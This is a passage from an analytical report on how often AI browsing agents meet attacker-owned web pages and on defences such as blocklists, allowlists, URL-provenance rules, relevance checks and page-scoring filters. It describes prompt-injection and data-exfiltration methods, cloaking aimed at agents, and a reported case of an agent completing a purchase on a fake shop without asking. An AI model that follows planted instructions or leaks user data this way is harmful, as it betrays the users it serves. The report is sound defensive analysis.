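They also praise ChatGPT Search for filtering out harmful material, since its answers cited only 13.2% of the risky addresses it retrieved. But in the donated conversations described earlier, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of all the addresses it received. It may therefore have cited risky pages about as often as any others, although the two figures come from different models and queries. A low citation rate alone doesn't show that a model recognises bad sites.

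The figures in the table don't measure how often an ordinary task leads to a malicious site, because each question came from the wording of a malicious page. The harmful sites also included gambling, piracy and adult sites. Someone searching for what these sites offer will find more of them than someone planning a holiday.

Zhang and colleagues used much more ordinary queries, mostly questions related to trending topics, to compare AI search engines with Google and Bing. They checked every domain on VirusTotal, which collected verdicts from 97 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. They counted 439 of the 125,555 domains as malicious, or about 0.35%.

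Among the six AI engines, the share of cited domains that were flagged ranged from 0.23% for Perplexity to 0.34% for Copilot and Grok, with ChatGPT at 0.32%. The share was 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. By this measure, the AI engines were no safer than ordinary search, but not clearly more dangerous. With only 439 flagged domains overall, small differences between the engines don't mean much.

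An engine with a higher share of flagged domains doesn't necessarily show them to more people. Grok had one of the highest shares among the AI engines, but 82% of its answers cited no website.

The flagged domains appeared in results for apparently harmless queries. More than half of the queries that returned a flagged domain were about entertainment, people and society, finance or sport. Three of these subjects (all except finance) made up 63% of all queries in the study, so this doesn't mean the four subjects are especially risky.

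### Why the answer isn't 13%

It is tempting to turn the share of flagged domains into a risk per task. Let *q* be the chance that any one result is flagged and *n* the number of results an agent receives. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one flagged result is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

ChatGPT averages 43 addresses per prompt, and 0.32% of its addresses are flagged. If each address is flagged independently, the chance that a search task receives at least one flagged site would be 1 − 0.9968^43, or about 13%, which is roughly one task in eight.

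That figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of the reach rate, or even as an upper or lower limit, first because *q* is a share of different domains, while the formula requires a share of places in the results. In *q*, Wikipedia counts once even if it fills thousands of places, the same as a flagged site that appears once.

The published numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of places filled by flagged domains. The top tenth of these domains, about 44, made up 59% of all flagged appearances, and the most frequent one appeared 137 times. Flagged domains therefore appeared at most about 10,200 times (44 × 137 / 0.59). Zhang and colleagues collected at least 2.9 million citations and search results, so flagged domains filled at most about 0.36% of the places across all eight engines. The true share is probably much lower, because the 44 domains are unlikely to have all appeared as often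 as the most frequent one. If the share were 0.1%, the formula would give about 4% instead of 13%.

The second problem is that flagged results are not independent. When two engines returned flagged domains for the same query, the domains tended to be largely the same, so some queries seem to lead to particular bad sites. When a Gemini answer cited any flagged domains, it cited 1.56 on average, even though Gemini cites few sources. In the older tests by Luo and colleagues, ChatGPT Search retrieved an average of about three risky addresses per keyword query, but it retrieved none for 39 of the 100 queries.

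Clustering like this reduces the number of tasks affected. If 0.32% of places really were flagged, 43 results would contain an average of 0.138 flagged results. If these always came in groups of three, only about 4.6% of tasks would receive any.

Other errors could make the 13% too low. Zhang and colleagues checked only the sites that the AI engines cited, but the 43 addresses include everything the search returned. The uncited sites are less popular on average, and nobody has measured whether security vendors flag them more often.

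The result also depends heavily on how many vendors must flag a domain for it to count as malicious. If one were enough, 3.1% of the domains would count, and the same formula would give 74%. Requiring three would reduce the share to 0.1% and the result to about 4%. The paper is also inconsistent about how many domains meet the two-vendor threshold, giving 439 in the main text and 646 in an appendix.

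Even a correct figure for flagged sites wouldn't measure how often agents reach attacker-owned pages, since flags also cover hacked sites and miss new domains. Many flagged sites may be designed to infect a person's browser and contain nothing that would influence an agent. Security vendors may never classify a page of false product reviews as malicious, and most content farms wouldn't be flagged either.

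Multiplying the 13% by the 15% of models that paid in Zscaler's test would not show that 2% of tasks end in theft, because the 13% covers domains with any kind of flag and the 15% comes from a test of one page designed to make agents pay.

The result depends heavily on what a researcher counts, and counting injected pages gives a much lower one. If an agent read 43 addresses chosen at random from the 1.2 billion in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, it would meet an injection about once in 1,800 tasks. The 13% figure is more than 200 times higher. This calculation doesn't estimate the reach rate either, because search engines don't choose pages at random and most of the injections seem fairly harmless.

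### How to measure the reach rate

A proper measurement would start with real tasks that people give to agents, sampled in proportion to how often they occur. Researchers would run the tasks on current agents with several search tools and save everything that enters the model's context, including snippets and pages not cited in the answer. They would save each page exactly as the agent received it, in case the attacker uses cloaking. Recording how the agent reached each page would also test premise 4.

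The researchers would then have to decide which pages were attacker-owned. They could start with vendors' flags, ideally checking again a few months later, when vendors had had time to discover new domains. Registration records could help separate new domains from old sites that had been hacked. People would also have to read a sample of the unflagged pages, looking for planted claims as well as hidden instructions.

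The sample would have to be large. If researchers find no attacker-owned pages in a random sample of tasks, they can be about 95% confident that the reach rate is below three divided by the number of tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tasks with no encounters. The sample should also include many narrow searches, such as those for obscure software or small local firms, where the rate may be much higher.

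The companies that run agents already have enough logs to do this, but outside researchers could start with the donated conversations. They could look up when each returned domain was registered and whether vendors have flagged it since. They wouldn't have the text of the pages at the time or any links the agent followed, but they could measure how often flagged and newly registered domains appear among all the addresses an agent receives, rather than only among the sites it cites.

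## Restricting which websites an agent may open

Nobody knows how often agents on ordinary tasks reach attacker-owned pages, but developers can make these visits rarer by limiting which addresses an agent's tools will open. They can check an address against a list, look at the age or reputation of its domain, check where the address came from, or score the page's text before the model reads it.

Most of these checks run when the agent opens an address. If the search tool has already loaded the text of every result into the model's context, such a check comes too late, so the developer has to apply the same limit to the search results.

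Suppose a user asks an agent to find free software for reading data from an old weather station. The search returns a forum, a hobbyist's two-month-old site with a working program, and an attacker's five-week-old site. The attacker's site contains a hidden instruction to open a second address on the same domain, with the user's email address added to the end. Opening it would give the attacker the email address, because a web server receives the full address a visitor requests. There are therefore two visits for the checks to stop, the one to the attacker's page and the one that leaks the user's data.

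### Lists of known bad sites

A blocklist stops an agent from opening sites that someone has already identified as harmful. It works the same way whether the agent got the address from a search result or a link, or by mistake. In the example, it would stop both visits, but only if the attacker's domain were on the list. The hobbyist's site would open normally.

The main weakness of blocklists is delay, which is also a problem when brand owners go to court to seize domains. After browsers blacklisted the redirection server used in the 2010 malware campaign, the attackers moved to another domain and the campaign recovered within days. An attacker who registers domains in bulk can have a replacement ready.

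A blocklist can also block honest sites, and how many depends on how many security vendors must flag a site before the list blocks it. Among the domains that Zhang and colleagues checked, requiring one flag would have blocked about nine times as many domains as requiring two, and a single vendor's flag is more likely to be a mistake.

Chrome's agent gets much the same protection from known bad sites as a person using Chrome, because Google's usual Safe Browsing scans run while the agent works (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). It can be hard to find out what other products do. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety.

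An agent may be less safe than a person using the same blocklist, because ordinary browsers also rely on their users to notice what the list misses. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that browsers assume a person is watching when they display a site's address and ask permission for sensitive operations. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

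That test shows what an agent might do on a fake site, but not whether an ordinary browser would have blocked the site. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to open the same live phishing pages in the agent's browser and an ordinary one at the same time, because blocklists change quickly. They would also need to record blocked pages separately from pages where the agent or person entered the user's details.

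### Lists of allowed sites

An allowlist lets the agent open only sites that someone has approved. In the example, the agent could not open the attacker's page, so it would never see the instruction to leak the email address. But it could not open the hobbyist's site either, so the user would get the software only if an approved site also offered it.

The Comet usage data suggest that an agent limited to the 16 most common destinations would have been unable to do roughly 36% of its tasks. The share would probably be higher in areas such as shopping for services, where no site dominates. A list of every domain with a Tranco rank would be far longer but would still leave out about half of the domains that AI search engines cited.

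An allowlist is most of a hindrance when the agent searches for obscure software or small local firms, and an attacker's new page is also most likely to appear in those searches. It barely hinders an office agent that files expenses on three known systems, but that agent was already unlikely to meet an attacker's page.

Approved sites can still lead to attackers. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects through trusted sites as one reason why lists of approved sites are not enough. An attacker can also post on an approved forum, hack an approved site or take over one of its abandoned subdomains. OpenAI further argues that strict lists cause frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

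Developers can reduce some of these risks by making the entries narrower. Anthropic lets them approve one section of a site, such as example.com/blog. On a shared platform, this could allow one organisation's pages without allowing everyone else's. Anthropic also warns that some letters from other alphabets look identical to Latin ones, so a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look exactly like amazon.com and may get past a filter. It recommends using plain Latin characters in the list and checking it regularly.

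### Age and reputation limits

A developer could instead block any domain that is too new or too little known. In the example, a minimum age of 90 days would block both the attacker's site and the hobbyist's.

An age limit stops an agent from opening newly registered domains, however it reaches them, but an attacker can wait for a domain to age or buy an old one. In one of Unit 42's cases, the attacker had owned the domain for 11 months before the researchers' models produced its name. Hacked sites would usually pass, as would hijacked subdomains, almost all of which belong to domains more than a year old. An age limit would still make a blocklist more useful, because an attacker whose domain was blocked could not replace it with a newly registered one and would need a stock of older domains to keep a campaign going.

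Small honest sites would lose the most. Suppose a search tool dropped every domain without a Tranco rank. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 43% of the domains ChatGPT cited had no rank, and security vendors had flagged 0.32% of all the domains it cited. Even if every flagged domain were unranked, more than 99% of the removed domains would be unflagged. A few of those might be hostile sites that nobody had reported, but most would probably belong to businesses, clubs and hobbyists.

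Search ranking already puts new sites at a disadvantage, and requiring a minimum age or popularity would also block the new sites that do rank. If many agents used such limits, new businesses might struggle to get the visitors they need to become established.

A milder restriction would let the agent read new sites but require the user's permission before it typed anything or paid there. The attacker's text could still influence the model, but the agent could not enter a card number on that site without the user knowing.

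### Where an address came from

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict which addresses an agent may open based on where the addresses came from, mainly to stop the second visit in the example, which leaks data. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested this kind of leak on a local system in which the agent automatically previewed links. The agent sent data out about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on the agent's written answer missed the leak because the answer looked normal.

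The problem is several years old. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how its author reported a leak of this kind in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, and also to Microsoft, which fixed it in Bing Chat that May.

OpenAI's rule depends on a web crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the page loads; otherwise, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user and lets them decide. The reasoning is that an address that became public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private information.

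In the example, the attacker's page is public. If the crawler has recorded it, the agent opens it without a warning, and the model reads the hidden instruction. If the model follows the instruction, it tries to open the second address. That address contains the user's email address, so the crawler has not recorded it and it does not load automatically. The rule prevents the leak but lets the agent reach the attacker's page. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

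A rule that lets an agent automatically open only pages a crawler has recorded adds little difficulty for an attacker who relies on search, because that attacker needs crawlers to find the page anyway. The rule is more useful against pages no crawler has seen, such as one an attacker created this morning and linked to in an email. It also stops the agent from automatically opening an address the model has invented, until someone registers the domain and the crawler records the page.

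OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the same mechanism covers navigation in its Atlas browser and both searches and navigation in Deep Research. The drawback is that users have to confirm more actions. In an example on OpenAI's help pages, a link opens a car search service and also reveals to the service that the user lives in London. That could be what the user wants, but the software can't be sure. OpenAI also asks users to confirm every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, which makes sites that turn away its crawler less convenient to visit.

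Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, excluding those that appear only in the model's own output. It would open the attacker's page because that address was in the search results. It would refuse the second address because the model put it together itself. OpenAI's rule gives the same result for this request.

Willison (2025) noticed that the tool accepts addresses from search results and fetched pages as well as from the user, including any link an attacker puts on a page the agent reads. He had initially hoped that it would accept only addresses from the user. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, describes a setting that lets developers turn off each source of addresses.

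With this setting, a developer could accept addresses from search results but not from pages the agent has fetched. The agent could open a forum thread from the search results, but not a new shop that someone had linked to in a reply. This would prevent most visits to attacker-owned websites through links, but it would also block every useful link the agent found on those pages. If the developer also turned off search results and the output of other tools, the agent could open only addresses the user supplied, as Willison had hoped. It could answer questions about those pages, but could not open any it found itself.

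According to the newer documentation, the fetch tool by default accepts addresses in the output of the developer's own tools, even if that output repeats something the model wrote. A program that prints the model's text could therefore make a forbidden address permitted, so Anthropic lets developers exclude particular tools from this default. The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or key, unless the user or developer supplied it.

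OpenAI's post and Anthropic's documentation give no figures for how many leaks these rules prevent or how many tasks they interrupt.

### Sites that are relevant to the task

In Google's approach for Chrome, access also depends on whether the agent needs the site. Parker describes the limits in terms of origins, each of which is roughly one website. In the full design, the browser keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent may only read content from one set, but may also click and type in the other. Before the agent visits a new origin, a separate model decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. This model receives no web pages, so an attacker can't influence it by hiding text on one. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the agent's model to known public ones.

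For the user with the weather station, a site that offers weather station software is relevant, so the agent may open it. A page that an attacker builds for a particular search will usually pass this test, because it has to be about the right subject to appear in the results. The second visit should fail, because the web address containing the email address isn't public.

The relevance test is more useful if the attacker tries to send the agent to another website. If the hidden instruction told the agent to open the user's webmail and copy a message, the browser should refuse, because webmail has nothing to do with weather stations. The limit is therefore better at restricting what a hijacked agent can reach than at keeping agents away from attackers.

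If the test is too strict, the agent can't open sites it needs. Parker says the balance is hard to get right at first, and that Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act. Google Cloud has since described the agent as limited to origins strictly relevant to its task. Parker gives no figures for how often the test allows a hostile site or blocks a useful one.

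Chrome's agent also asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, which it recognises from a list. A new imitation of a bank wouldn't be on that list, but the agent should still ask before it makes a payment on any site.

In the full design, Chrome also prevents the model from seeing embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. Iqbal found that this protection has a gap, because other companies' code often writes material directly into a page and the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site.

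Iqbal's alternative tracks which party created each part of the page, shows the model one part at a time, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past the planning stage, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. With a conventional planner, 73.1% got through. The alternative disrupted 3.7% of tasks. But Iqbal assumes that the site's owner is honest and excludes attackers who control the site. On an attacker-owned page, the owner is the attacker, so correctly identifying the owner's text would not help.

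### Scoring pages before the model reads them

Another option is to inspect the text of search results and remove suspicious pages before they reach the model. This can work even if the search tool loads every result into the context. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *SearchInject*.

The filter gives each page three scores: how relevant it is to the query (*r*), how much it looks like search manipulation (*a*), and how much its text resembles an instruction (*i*). It combines them into a risk score:

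*s* = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

The values of *b* and the β's come from training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms let signs of manipulation or instructions count differently on pages that match the query well. The filter removes a page if *s* is above about 0.974 and replaces it with the next acceptable page from the top 100 results.

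Zhou and colleagues chose that threshold on a separate set of queries, aiming to catch as many attack pages as possible while removing no more than 0.5% of clean ones. At that setting, the filter caught about 80% of attack pages.

They then tested it on 300 new queries from a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each query, they made four attack pages, each promoted in a different way, which gave 1,200 cases per search method. The table shows how often the attack page was among the ten results that reached the model.

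| Search method | Without the filter | With the filter | Clean pages wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Latent semantic analysis (related words) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The filter kept out more than four-fifths of the attack pages that would otherwise have reached the model, and the ranking of clean results hardly changed. But the filter slightly exceeded the 0.5% limit with every search method. It also had trouble with instructions that resembled ordinary text, and in the combined search it let through half of the attack pages whose instructions read like questions about sentiment.

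Even 0.6% may be a substantial loss for an agent that receives many results. If each of the 43 addresses in ChatGPT's average list had an independent 0.6% chance of wrongful removal, about 23% of search tasks would lose at least one clean page. Usually another page would be just as useful, but on a narrow subject the lost page might be the only one with a good answer. Zhou and colleagues also note that an average can hide the repeated removal of one publisher's pages.

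If attack pages are rare, most of the pages a filter removes will be clean. If one result in 10,000 is hostile, for example, the filter would remove about 60 clean pages per 10,000 results and catch the hostile one about 80% of the time. It would therefore remove roughly 75 clean pages for each hostile one.

The main test measured whether attack pages reached the model, not whether the model obeyed them. Zhou and colleagues ran a follow-up with 104 attack pages and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed 83 of the pages. Even without the filter, the researchers confirmed no hijacks, though they couldn't resolve a few cases. They acknowledge that the follow-up therefore can't show whether the filter makes attacks less successful. The two human reviewers they had planned to use were unavailable, and the researchers finalized the automatic checks only after seeing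 preliminary results.

The test conditions also favoured the filter. All four ways of promoting a page had appeared during the filter's development, and the attackers didn't adapt to it, whereas a real attacker could revise a page until it passed. The collection had no links, domain ages or publisher reputations, so the results show only what a filter can do with text.

A filter that looks for instructions would probably miss pages that persuade an agent with false claims, and those were the most effective attacks in the product endorsement tests. OpenAI similarly says that "AI firewalls", which try to sort hostile inputs from normal ones, don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising a manipulative message can be as hard as recognising a lie.

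### Sites that treat agents differently

Scanning websites in advance relies on the agent later receiving the same page. A site that can recognise agents could use cloaking, showing a harmless page to scanners and people and a hostile one to agents.

Websites can probably recognise many of today's agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded visits by 56 students and seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to book flights, shop or use a forum. A classifier trained on these visits could distinguish the agents from the students and from one another, mostly by how they behaved on the page. Cloudflare, a company that helps websites detect bots, detected only one of the seven agents. The study covered a few tasks on one site, and future agents may behave more like people.

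An agent can't prevent this just by not disclosing that it is AI, because the classifier worked without that disclosure. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined don't tell other parties by default that they are AI.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested cloaking against agents on a small internal website. People saw ordinary software documentation, while agents saw a page that asked for a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on a coding agent with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model ran, and all three are now old. The test shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use it on the live web.

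Cloaking weakens blocklists because scanners may never receive the hostile page and so never report it. It also evades a filter that scores a stored copy of a page if the agent later opens the live version. OpenAI's index has the same limitation, since it records that an address is public but doesn't guarantee what the page will contain when an agent opens it. Allowlists and age limits don't depend on the page's content, so cloaking doesn't directly affect them.

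Scanners could imitate agents so that a site serves them its hostile version, and Zychlinski suggests that security services develop crawlers able to detect cloaking. A developer can also check the text the agent receives. According to Parker, Chrome's agent checks every page it sees for prompt injection while it works. Cloaking can't hide text from that check without also hiding it from the agent, but the check still has to recognise the text as an attack.
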